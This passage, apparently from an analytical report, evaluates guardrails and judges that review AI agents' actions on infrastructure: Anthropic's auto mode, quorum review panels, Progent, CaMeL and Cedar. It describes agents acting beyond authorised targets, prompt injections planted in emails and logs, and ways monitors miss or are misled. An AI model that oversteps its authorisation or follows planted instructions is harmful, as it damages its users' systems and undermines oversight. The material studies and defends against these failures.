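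The test also favoured the judge, whose main weakness is inferring consent that the user hasn't given. A planted, clearly dangerous command offers little basis for that mistake. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands in the study, so a high catch rate could partly reflect a tendency to refuse too much.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Many of the plan rejections may have nothing to do with safety, but they at least suggest that people read the plans.

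### Flagged sessions and planted attacks

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A language model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

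This comparison covers real work, but users chose which mode to run, and they may use manual approval for riskier projects. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged twice as many harmless auto mode sessions, auto mode's percentage would fall even if harm did not. Anthropic has not published how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

The retest by Apollo Research, in which misses fell from 12% to 7%, is better evidence that a specific change helped, because Apollo kept some of its attacks secret. The 12% and 7% pool those attacks with others that Anthropic had seen and worked on. Given the changes that Anthropic reports for the secret ones (about half of the earlier misses caught, about 2% of the earlier catches lost), a starting miss rate of 12% would have become

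0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% ≈ 8%

so most of the improvement carried over to attacks that Anthropic could not prepare for. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use. It also hasn't published a false-positive rate for the improved version, so the 0.4% from March describes an older one.

A third commissioned test provides little evidence about how well the judge works, because the models resisted almost every attack without it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But with all permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%.

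### An independent test among near neighbours

All of these figures come from Anthropic or firms it commissioned. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports what it describes as the first independent evaluation, carried out in April. It tested how auto mode handles requests whose aim is clear but whose exact limits are not.

They wrote 128 requests covering four kinds of work: cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, deleting old stored files, deleting old code branches and restarting faulty services. Within each kind, they varied how directly the request was worded, how many targets it might cover, and whether it concerned a low-risk or high-risk system. For example, "Cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a" names its target, while "the stale jobs" in "ticket range 48xx" leaves the agent to work out which jobs the user means.

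A fixed rule based on ticket number, owner and environment determined which targets the user had authorised for each request. The forbidden targets closely resembled the permitted ones. In several cases, the agent was allowed to cancel job-dev-4812-a but not to touch job-dev-4812-s.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the requests in isolated test environments and attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another Claude model labelled each action as safe or unsafe by comparing its targets with the authorised list. A person checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 44, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Reversing all six disputed labels would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

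Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, or 81.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones.

| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Safe actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling cluster jobs | 32 | 17 (53%) | 57 | 6 (11%) |
| Deleting stored files | 84 | 78 (93%) | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| Deleting branches | 22 | 17 (77%) | 10 | 2 (20%) |
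| Restarting services | 4 | 3 (75%) | 40 | 13 (33%) |
| **All actions** | **142** | **115 (81%)** | **111** | **22 (20%)** |
| **Only actions the judge reviewed** | **91** | **64 (70%)** | **69** | **22 (32%)** |

Excluding the stored-file requests, which strongly affect the overall miss rate, auto mode missed 37 of 58 unsafe actions (64%). Many of the misses on stored files happened because the agent edited a file in the project folder that listed the stored files, and auto mode allows such edits without sending them to the judge. Across the four jobs, 93 of the 253 actions were file edits of this kind, and 51 of those edits were unsafe. The agent edited files when it couldn't find the usual command, and wasn't trying to avoid the guardrail.

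This part of the result may not carry over to real infrastructure. In the test, the list stood in for the storage system, so changing it counted as deleting the files, but removing a line from a local list would not normally delete anything from a real cloud store. A closer match is a Terraform project, where an edit has no effect until somebody applies it. If the agent applies the edit with a shell command, that command goes to the judge. But some companies apply edits automatically once they reach a shared repository, so the judge has to catch the problem when the agent uploads the edit.

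This doesn't explain the 70% miss rate among actions that the judge did review. The judge was also stricter about high-risk systems, but not much more accurate. The overall miss rate was 88% for low-risk systems and 75% for high-risk ones, while the share of safe actions blocked rose from 9% to 35%.

Ji and colleagues suspect that the judge reacts to rough signs of danger, such as a command with many targets, instead of checking whether each target belongs to the user. Auto mode did miss a smaller share of unsafe actions when a request covered many targets (78%) than when it named one (94%). But the mix of jobs explains part of this difference, and the trend is weak within each job. The wording of the request made no clear difference, so the test doesn't confirm that vaguer requests lead to more misses.

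### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

Ji and colleagues themselves say that their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the two tests contain different kinds of action.

An employee refused or somebody later flagged each of Anthropic's 52 actions, so a person could see that something was wrong. In the independent test, many of the unsafe actions look right. For example, the user asks the agent to cancel a stale job, and the agent picks one whose name differs by one letter. To catch the mistake, the judge would have to know whose job it is. The agent can look this up, but the answer is a tool result, which Anthropic removes from the judge's input. Ji and colleagues conclude that checking authorisation properly would require information about the environment that the judge's design deliberately leaves out.

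So a company's own miss rate depends on which mistakes its agents make. Suppose a tenth of the dangerous actions resemble those in the independent test and the rest resemble Anthropic's 52. The overall miss rate would then be

0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 81% ≈ 23%

If half of them resembled the independent test, it would be 49%.

Nobody has measured this mix. It is probably less favourable for agents that run infrastructure than for coding agents, because a cluster or a cloud account is full of similarly named things with different owners. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a later study also with Ji as first author, describes underspecified requests as common in operations work. It found that agents consistently overstepped such requests, whichever model they used.

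### Wider use and newer tests

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Enterprise customers, and developers who reach Claude through a cloud provider, still had to switch it on. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 then made it the starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week. It noted that its published data covers only Claude Code.

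In two newer independent studies, auto mode was among the more permissive defences. Sharma and colleagues tested it in September on simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. For each task, they generated actions that the task did not need and weighted each by the harm it could do, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible payment. Auto mode allowed 30% of these actions by weight, while four other defences in their standard form allowed between 8% and 13%. But auto mode refused only 1.3% to 2.5% of the actions that a task permitted but did not strictly require, while the others refused between 5% and 40%.

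An unneeded action may still be authorised, since few users would mind an agent checking a balance. The 30% is therefore not a miss rate as Anthropic uses the term. But the two figures together are consistent with a guardrail that Anthropic built to interrupt people as little as possible.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) covers a different gap in the judge's information. A project can define its own commands, so `make clean` may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroys a file, and paired each with a harmless version that has the same request and command. With auto mode, 63% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

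They then replaced the judge with their own guardrail, Caper, which runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, shows another language model what changed, and undoes the changes if that model rejects them. With Caper in the same position inside Claude Code, only 7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 2% of the harmless twins, against 4% for auto mode. The experiment used an OpenAI model as the judge in both cases and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so the 63% doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it. The comparison does show how much better a judge performs when it can see what a command does.

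Caper helps less with infrastructure. Its sealed copy has no network connection, so a request to delete a disk at a hosting company would fail there. If Caper let the request through, it could not undo the deletion.

Some users add stricter checks to the judge. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid the most dangerous commands outright in their settings. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks every action himself when a session touches production infrastructure.

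Anthropic also recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production. That advice is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own study, in which even people who were fresh missed five out of six dangerous commands. The advice makes sense only if the reviewer is more careful than the testers were, which is more likely when there are few requests and the reviewer knows the system. Kunsman's sessions last about twenty minutes, and he says he weighs how catastrophic a mistake would be.

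## Reviewers that are given the state of the infrastructure

Auto mode's judge isn't given the output of the agent's tools, so it can't look up who owns a job that the agent tries to cancel. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, which He and Yu released in June 2026, several language models instead read the proposed change, the agent's evidence for it and a current record of the systems it would affect, and then vote.

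In the paper's tests, this panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, while an agent that checked its own changes approved 18.5%. But the two arrangements differ in so many ways that the test doesn't show how much the voting contributed. The figures also leave out changes with incomplete evidence, where reviewers who depend on that evidence are most at risk of error.

### From a proposal to a vote

Under He and Yu's design, an agent can't delete anything itself. It submits an execution contract, which states the proposed change and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. The agent that misread the directory name `active` and set out to delete a production database's only restore points would have had to submit such a contract first.

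The contract comes with an evidence chain, a signed log of what the agent observed, which tools it ran and what it concluded. In this case, the log would contain the reading that showed the backup volume nearly full, the directory listing and the agent's mistaken belief about the word "active".

The control plane, the trusted software that manages the infrastructure, then scores how much harm the change could do. It uses ratings between 0 and 1 for blast radius (*B*), the privileges the change needs (*P*), irreversibility (*I*), the sensitivity of the data (*D*) and gaps in the evidence (*U*):

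*R*₀ = max(*B* × *P*, γ*I*, λ*D*)

*R* = 1 − (1 − *R*₀)(1 − η*U*)

The company sets the constants γ, λ and η. With invented ratings, the backup deletion might have *B* = 0.1, *P* = 0.5, *D* = 0.5, *U* = 0.4, and *I* = 1 because nobody can undo it. If γ and λ are 0.9 and η is 0.5, then *R*₀ is 0.9 and *R* is 0.92. The average of *B*, *P*, *D* and *I* would be about 0.53. Taking the maximum keeps the score high when a loss is permanent, even if the blast radius is small.

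The score determines how many reviewers read the contract. The prototype uses two, four or seven. The control plane picks reviewers with different models and roles, such as security auditor, database administrator or backup specialist. It avoids pairs that have often made the same mistakes. Each reviewer runs in a sealed container and can't change anything. The control plane fetches the record of the system's state for the reviewers, so the agent can't misreport it.

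Each reviewer approves or rejects the change. The control plane gives each vote a confidence score *c*ᵢ, based partly on the reviewer's past accuracy, and a weight *w*ᵢ for its expertise. The change passes only if the sum of *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ over the approving reviewers reaches a threshold, which rises with *R*. Some roles also have a veto, so if the backup specialist confidently rejects the deletion, it is blocked even with six approvals. Finally, a gate checks the signatures, repeats the selection to make sure nobody has swapped the reviewers, and runs the change.

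*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) ties each approval to one numbered version of the system's state, and the approval expires if the state changes before it is used. To avoid constant re-reviews, parts of the infrastructure are numbered separately, which could let through two changes that are safe only one at a time. For example, two agents might each get permission to take a different node out of a three-node service that needs two, leaving only one running. Each approval is reasonable given the state the reviewers see. The paper concludes that such agents need a shared system for reserving capacity, which He and Yu have not built.

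### A condition that counts volumes

He and Yu include a sample contract for a safer job, deleting backup files more than 30 days old. One of its conditions is named "active-restores-exist", but its query only checks that at least one backup volume exists. An agent could delete every restore point on the volume and the condition would still hold, because the volume would remain.

The gate would not catch this because it only checks that the conditions are structurally sound, so the reviewers would have to notice it. Whether they do depends partly on what the control plane lets each role read. A backup specialist with a list of restore points can see that the agent has misread the directory's name, but a reviewer without that list has only the agent's explanation.

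A better query would count the restore points that would remain after the deletion. If the count is zero, the gate could refuse the change without calling a language model.

### The test on 500 invented changes

He and Yu generated 500 scenarios from templates: 180 on Kubernetes, 160 on databases, and 160 on identity and network security. They labelled 310 safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous. They used 100 scenarios to calibrate the reviewers, then ran each remaining safe or unsafe scenario five times, which gave 600 trials with unsafe changes and 1,250 with safe ones.

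| | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Static rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Agent checks its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one compact model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The 0.3% is 2 approvals in 600 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 0.8%. The full panel also rejected fewer safe changes than the agent did when it checked itself. But if one change in 100 were unsafe, the panel would reject about 10 unsafe changes and 31 safe ones in every 1,000, so about three quarters of its rejections would be mistakes.

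In the paper's "single-agent validation", an agent checks a change it has just proposed, which makes it a poor judge. The test doesn't include a single independent reviewer with a strong model and the same records, so it doesn't show how much having several reviewers helps. The one-model panel is also a weak comparison because all its members use a compact model, while the full panel includes two frontier models. The full panel may have won because some of its reviewers used stronger models.

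The static rules received the structured request but not the agent's evidence. He and Yu labelled the scenarios with deterministic tests of the state, the change, its conditions and the evidence, then checked the labels by hand. A program with the same information could therefore have sorted most of these changes correctly, so the experiment doesn't show that the task requires a language model. Such tests are harder to write for a live system than for a set of templates. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guardrail that would make a fairer comparison. It checks each action against trusted records and applies policies written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

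The published miss rate for the static rules is also odd. A rule always gives the same verdict on the same request, so the rules should miss a whole number of the 120 unsafe changes, such as 41 (34.2%) or 42 (35.0%). The reported 34.7% falls between these. He and Yu may have varied the requests between runs, but they don't say so.

He and Yu also tested the panel with one part removed at a time. With generic roles in place of the specialist ones, the panel approved 14.8% of unsafe changes and rejected 15.1% of safe ones. Without the veto, it approved 3.7% of unsafe changes and rejected 2.6% of safe ones. The panel's accuracy therefore depends heavily on having a reviewer who is looking for the right problem. However, the roles suit this test unusually well. For example, one of the dangers in the templates is the loss of the only backup, and one of the reviewers is a backup specialist. A company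 can't expect a rate as low as 0.3% for accidents that no role was written to look for.

Review took a median of 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes and 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones, and cost between half a cent and eight cents per change. That is acceptable for a firewall change or a database migration. The paper compares these times with a median of 12 minutes for human review, a figure it assumes rather than measures. The paper gives no separate results for the three domains.

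### The ambiguous changes

An ambiguous scenario lacks information that a reviewer needs. In one, an agent proposes to replace a database password, but the evidence doesn't show whether the programs that use it are ready for the new one. He and Yu say a cautious reviewer should reject such a change or ask for more information, but they leave these scenarios out of the safety figures and don't report them separately.

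The test set has 30 ambiguous scenarios and 120 unsafe ones. The panel approved between about 0.3% and about 20% of the changes that should not have gone ahead, depending on how many of the ambiguous ones it stopped.

The omission matters because a panel like this depends on its records, and real records have gaps. The design allows for gaps by raising the risk score, and therefore the threshold, when evidence is missing. But a reviewer can only approve or reject, and one that doesn't notice a gap may approve with confidence.

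### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Suppose three reviewers each wrongly approve 18.5% of unsafe changes. If their errors are independent, requiring all three to approve lets through 0.185³, or 0.6%, of unsafe changes, and requiring a majority lets through 3 × 0.185² × 0.815 + 0.185³, or 9.0%. If they always err on the same changes, both rules let through 18.5%, and the second and third reviewers add expense without catching any more unsafe changes.

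In a simple model of the cases in between, all three reviewers give one common answer on a share ρ of changes and decide independently on the rest. The correlation between any two reviewers' errors is then ρ.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Approved by majority | Approved unanimously |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| 0.39 | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| 0.56 | 14.3% | 10.6% |
| 1 | 18.5% | 18.5% |

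Requiring unanimous approval depends heavily on the reviewers being independent, and a correlation of just 0.1 between them roughly quadruples the error rate. Unanimity also stops more safe changes. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 8.7% of them, three independent reviewers who must all approve a change will reject 23.9%.

The 0.39 and 0.56 in the table come from experiments. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, even though they come from three different companies. A standard formula converts *n* reviewers with average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

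*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

For these three models, the result is 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, making them worth about 2.2 independent votes. On three sets of language questions, the panel did no better than its most accurate member. Neither study involves infrastructure, where correlations could be higher or lower.

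Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent, but it doesn't necessarily make a panel more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small ones, and the eleven were equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Their majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok on their own.

He and Yu simulated how their panel would do if its errors were more strongly correlated. It approved 0.1% of unsafe changes with no correlation, 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5 and 8.4% when errors were fully shared. These results suggest it would approve around 1% at the correlation Hossain and colleagues measured. That is far better than the three reviewers in the table, presumably because the panel has more and better reviewers and allows vetoes. In the same simulation, the one-model panel approved 21.0% only when errors were fully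 shared. It also approved 21.0% in the main test, so asking the same compact model several times was apparently no better than asking it once.

The paper doesn't report how strongly its real reviewers' errors were correlated. Its calibration set contains only 30 unsafe changes, or about 10 per domain, so a reviewer that misses 10% of them would miss about one per domain. That is far too few to establish whether two reviewers tend to miss the same changes.

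*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) examines how shared errors affect the voting threshold. Suppose a panel has *N* reviewers, of whom an attacker might control *f*. Of the honest reviewers, *e* might endorse the same bad change and *u* might fail to support a good one. The threshold must then be higher than the *f* + *e* approvals a bad change could collect, but no higher than the *N* − *f* − *u* approvals a good one can count on.

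With seven reviewers, *f* = 1 and *u* = 1, a good change will get at least five approvals. If up to two honest reviewers might share a mistake, a bad change could get three approvals, so a threshold of four or five will pass the good change and block the bad one. If four might share a mistake, a bad change could also get five approvals, so no threshold can be sure to do both.

### Counting measurements instead of opinions

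Reviewers can also share an error because they read the same record. If the list of restore points is wrong, seven different models may all approve the deletion. By November 2026, He and Yu had stopped counting reviewers' votes as evidence of safety. Their paper *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) counts independent measurements instead.

In the paper's example, the main copy of a database stops answering. If it has crashed, the right remedy is to promote a replica, a standby copy, to replace it. But if a network fault has cut it off from the monitoring while it still accepts data, promoting a replica would leave two main copies that accumulate different data.

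A deterministic program keeps a list of possible explanations and allows a change only if it is safe under every explanation that the measurements haven't ruled out. The program counts a check through a separate management connection as independent, but not more checks over the same broken network connection. If the case is still unclear, it permits only further measurements. Language models can suggest explanations and remedies, but they have no part in deciding whether a change is allowed.

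In a pilot with 40 cases, an early version with strict checks blocked every unsafe action but fixed none of the 19 incidents that called for action. He and Yu then let the models correct badly formed submissions and request more measurements. They report no unsafe approvals in later tests as long as the system's assumptions hold, though they labelled those tests themselves. They concede that in small, well-structured cases, an ordinary deterministic controller is faster, cheaper and more reliable than a language model.

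### Policies written in plain English

*InfrastructureSentinel* (Kumar, Tripathy and colleagues, AAAI conference, 2026) describes a guardrail from Hewlett Packard Enterprise that uses one language model to enforce policies a company writes in plain English. Under one example policy, only a "super-admin" may remove more than five virtual machines in a single request.

The model checks the user's request, then the agent's plan, then each action just before it runs, and finally the outcome. It takes into account the user's role, the time, any maintenance window and the state of the systems. The check just before each action can stop a command that was safe when the model approved the plan but is dangerous now, for example because a backup has started.

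| Share of attacks detected | No guardrail | Language model as a filter | *InfrastructureSentinel* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 5% | 60% | over 90% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 2% | 25% | over 85% |
| Malicious tools | 10% | 15% | over 88% |
| Command injection | 15% | 50% | over 76% |
| Breaches of contextual policy | 0% | 20% | over 50% |

The guardrail wrongly blocked fewer than 10% of legitimate requests. Kumar and colleagues don't report how many cases they tested, how long the checks took or which model made the decisions, so the table is only a rough indication.

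The guardrail did worst on contextual policies, which were supposed to be its strength. One of the test policies allows deletions of more than a gigabyte only at weekends. A few lines of code that check the size and the date could enforce this without judgement. A compliance officer can write the policy in plain English, but a language model that reinterprets it for every action can misread it on any of them. A company could instead have a model turn such a policy into code once, and have an engineer test the code.

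Kumar and colleagues argue that if one layer misses a threat, another can catch it. But the same model interprets the same policies at every layer, so it may well repeat its mistake. They don't report how the layers perform separately.

### What richer context lets in

Extra context can mislead a reviewer even if it is true and harmless. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrail models on thousands of harmful requests, with and without passages from Wikipedia. The passages changed 11% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. A single passage caused most of the effect, and telling the models to reason harder helped little.

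These are older models, and the passages were irrelevant to the right verdict, unlike a list of restore points when the decision is whether to delete a backup. The result supports giving reviewers the records that could change their verdict, but not everything the agent has read.

Hostile material is a greater risk. The evidence chain can include an error message that an outsider wrote, and every reviewer on the panel may read it. He and Yu put the evidence into structured fields, mark it as data and use different models as reviewers in the hope that one attack won't fool them all. None of the templates they list tests an attack on the reviewers, so the 0.3% is little evidence of how well this works. A planted but plausible diagnosis, like the ones that fooled agents through their logs, needn't contain any instruction for these defences to catch. The signatures don't help either. He and Yu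 write in the *KedgeFlow* paper that "a signed source can still be wrong", since a signature only proves who recorded a statement.

The records can also leak. If the reviewers run on an outside company's models, that company receives details of the infrastructure. He and Yu's prototype removes keys and internal network addresses before it sends anything, but a reviewer may need those addresses to judge a firewall change.

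A guardrail can avoid much of this by looking up a few facts itself and passing them to the reviewer in fixed fields. For the backup deletion, the single field "restore points left after this change: 0" would be enough. The reviewer then needs neither the agent's explanation nor the logs, and an attacker would have to falsify the backup catalogue to change that number. This doesn't work if the deciding fact exists only in free text, such as a ticket in which an engineer asked for the deletion. Somebody then has to read the ticket, and the guardrail has to verify that the engineer wrote it.

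## What makes a threat decidable by rule

Dangerous actions on all four kinds of system divide in much the same way between those a rule can catch and those that need judgement. For example, a program can count the restore points that a deletion would leave, but someone has to read the ticket in which an engineer requested it. This table covers cloud identity, databases, networks and observability, in that order. "Text" means that the deciding fact is in the action itself, "record" means that a guardrail can look it up, and "authorisation" means that it depends on what somebody asked for or permitted.

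| Threat | Harmless twin | Deciding fact | Where it lies | Cheapest adequate check | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant an administrator role for a billing request | The same grant to a new administrator | What the user asked for | authorisation | Surface rule that sends every such grant to a person | Smaller excesses, such as a role that can change payment details |
| Grant access with a wildcard | A wildcard with a sound condition | Which requests the whole policy permits | text | Logical analysis of the policy | Whether the owner wants that access |
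| Add the last grant on a path to administrator power | The same grant to someone with few permissions | What the recipient can already do | record | Path search through the account's settings | Who should be an administrator |
| Read a secret to steal it | Read it to repair the program that uses it | Which secrets the program uses, and whether anyone asked for the repair | record and authorisation | Credentials limited to that program's secrets | Whether anyone wanted the repair |
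| Delete a live volume | Delete a staging volume | Which environment uses the volume | record | Look-up of the environment, with delayed deletion behind it | Live volumes that somebody does want to delete |
| Delete rows with too wide a filter | The same statement on a test table | Which database it reaches, and how many rows the task calls for | record and authorisation | Environment label and row count | The right number, if nobody gave one |
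| Copy out the customer table | Export it for a mailing | Who asked for the data, and where it is going | authorisation | A view without contact details | Tasks that need those details |
| Upload secrets to an outsider's bucket | Upload a build to the team's bucket | Who owns the bucket | record | Ownership condition on every upload | Uploads to the company's own public pages |
| Publish a confidential report | Publish a released one | Whether anyone approved publication | authorisation | Look-up of who can read the destination, then a question to the user | Whether the user is entitled to approve it |
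| Open a database to the whole internet | Open a public website | What the firewall protects | record | Surface rule for `0.0.0.0/0` that exempts websites | Narrower ranges |
| Open a database to the internal network | The same range, where every machine needs access | Which connections the task needs | record and authorisation | Reachability analysis | How much spare access is acceptable |
| Switch off an audit log | Retire a test system | Whether the system is still in use | record | Surface rule | Partial cuts, such as shorter retention |
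| Raise an alert's threshold in an outage | Raise it because a sensor is faulty | Whether customers' requests are failing | record | Error rate without the sensor | Faults whose source nobody knows |
| Search logs for usable tokens | Search them to find out why logins fail | What the task needs from the results | authorisation | Redaction before storage | Older logs that still contain tokens |

Only the wildcard grant can be decided from its text alone. Six rows depend on a fact held in a record, four depend on whether the action was authorised, and three depend on both. The counts don't show how often each threat occurs, since a row can stand for any number of incidents.

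### Look-up cases and authorisation cases

Yang calls a threat semantic if a harmless action looks the same on the surface. Deleting a live volume and publishing a confidential report both fit this definition, and Yang holds that both need a judge. But a short program can tell whether the deletion is harmful by looking up which environment uses the volume. A program can't look up whether the user wants the report published unless somebody has recorded it.

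One way to tell whether a threat needs judgement is to ask whether the action could be acceptable if the user had made a different request. Sending the company's secrets to an outsider's bucket would still be wrong, so a rule can block it. Publishing the report might be fine, so that decision needs judgement about what the user wanted. A look-up is enough when the company has already set a general policy, such as that agents never delete live volumes, and only the facts of each case need checking.

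The rules Yang added check only an action's text and parameters, so AgentTrust's results, including the unchanged database score, don't show how well a rule would work if it could also look up information about the environment.

A check can also be adequate without examining the fact that decides whether an action is a threat. Surface rules work for administrator roles and audit logs because exceptions are rare enough for a person to handle. Removing contact details or tokens before the agent sees the data works because the agent's reasons for looking then matter much less.

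### Wrong labels and missing records

One argument for using a judge is that rules look up records, which can have gaps or wrong labels. Suppose 2% of a company's live volumes are labelled "staging". A rule that trusts the label will allow every mistaken deletion of those volumes until somebody corrects the labels. A judge might notice that a "staging" volume is called `customers-live` and receives new data every second.

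A rule could check the name and the activity too, but only if its author thought of them. Ten yes-or-no facts about an action can combine in 1,024 (2¹⁰) ways. A company has to pay an engineer to decide which combinations to allow, and that takes the same kind of judgement the rule was supposed to replace.

This is a good reply, and it shows that look-ups can't cover every threat, but it is a weaker argument for judges. A judge that receives only the label will be wrong whenever the label is wrong, so the company has to collect the name and the activity either way. A rule can also treat a missing label as "live", so that a gap in the records causes an interruption instead of a loss. And most of the 1,024 combinations never matter. Two facts, the environment and the number of rows, were enough to sort the three deletions in the customer-table example.

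Whether a rule is worth its cost depends on how often the agent takes the action. He and Yu's panel cost up to eight cents per change. At eight cents, a rule that costs $1,000 to write and test has to replace 12,500 reviews to pay for itself. That takes about four months if the agent takes the action 100 times a day, but if it takes the action only twice a year, the rule will never realistically pay for itself. So it makes sense to write rules for frequent actions and for those whose failure would be disastrous, and to leave rare, unusual ones to a judge.

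### Progent: a new policy for each task

A company can't write a rule in advance for every request a user might make. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules when the request arrives, and a deterministic program then checks every action against them.

A Progent rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum, a list of permitted values or a text pattern. Rules that forbid override rules that allow, and Progent blocks any action that matches no rule. The agent then receives an error message with the reason and can try something else.

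In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The model proposes adding the tools for this, and once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, it narrows the policy to that recipient. Two of the four resulting rules are, in simplified form:

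```
allow   read_emails       if   recent = 20
allow   send_slack_msg    if   to = "alice"
```

One of the 20 emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt.

The planted text might also fool the model that writes the rules. To guard against this, Progent compares each proposed policy with the current one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of actions that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

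*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

An SMT solver of the kind that AWS uses to compare access policies checks whether an updated policy allows anything the old one did not, for every possible argument. Any update that allows something new needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions. In tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

The solver detects when a policy has expanded, but it can't determine whether the user authorised the expansion. Adding the Slack tools and adding the stranger's address both expand the policy, and both originate in an email. Somebody still has to work out which of them the user wants, though far less often than once per action.

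Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks with planted instructions. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, messaging, travel and office work, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

To simulate a careless user, the researchers approved every expansion automatically, so the headline results, including the 1.0%, measure how well OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the rules rather than how well the solver protects. The first policy alone, which the model writes before it reads any outside text, brought the rate down to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

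The tests also provide little evidence about infrastructure, where an overeager agent may be a bigger problem than a planted instruction. Progent starts from the user's request, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can produce a policy that allows too much. A request such as "Clean up the PR" would be as much of a problem for Progent as it was for auto mode's judge.

Progent could still help with clearer requests. If a user asks the agent to delete unused staging volumes, the agent has to list them first, and the model could then restrict the deletion rule to the listed identifiers. The rule would block the deletion of a live volume, as long as the hosting company's list is correct.

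*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write, and that hostile text might lead an update to relax the rules. The second objection apparently concerns an earlier version, since Progent now requires approval for such updates. The first objection still applies. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules stopped all of these attacks because the researchers who wrote them knew which tools to trust.

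### CaMeL: a plan that later text cannot change

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, controls where data may go as well as which tools an agent may use. As Shi and colleagues describe it, CaMeL uses the user's request to plan the agent's steps and how data will pass between them. Text the agent reads later can't change this plan.

Suppose a user asks an agent to count the failed logins in a log and send the number to the engineer on duty. The plan is to read the log, count the entries and send the result. An instruction planted in the log might distort the count, but it can't add a step that sends the log to someone else. A similar policy might allow a password from the secret store to go only to the program it belongs to. This would settle many twin pairs without requiring a judgement about the agent's motives.

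Developers have to rebuild the agent around the plan, and Shi and colleagues also report a loss of usefulness. That loss could be larger for an agent that investigates outages. Its next step depends on what it found in the last log, so a plan fixed at the start would have to include every branch it might need. A fixed plan also wouldn't expose a false diagnosis. If the plan is "find the cause and apply the matching repair", a planted explanation can still lead the agent to the wrong repair.

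### Cedar: rules at the gateway

AWS sells a guardrail that relies on policies written by the customer. It has been generally available since March 2026 as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools and checks each action against policies in Cedar, a language that AWS designed for access rules. Like Progent, the gateway blocks any action that no policy permits, and a policy that forbids an action overrides one that permits it. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the gateway also hides tools that the policies would always deny, so the agent doesn't try to use them.

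AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* has an example in which only a user called John may issue refunds, and only of $500 or less. Shortened, the policy is:

```
permit   process_refund
when     username == "John"   and   amount < 500
```

The username comes from John's login, so the model can't invent it. The model supplies the amount, but the gateway compares it with the limit regardless of how the model chose it.

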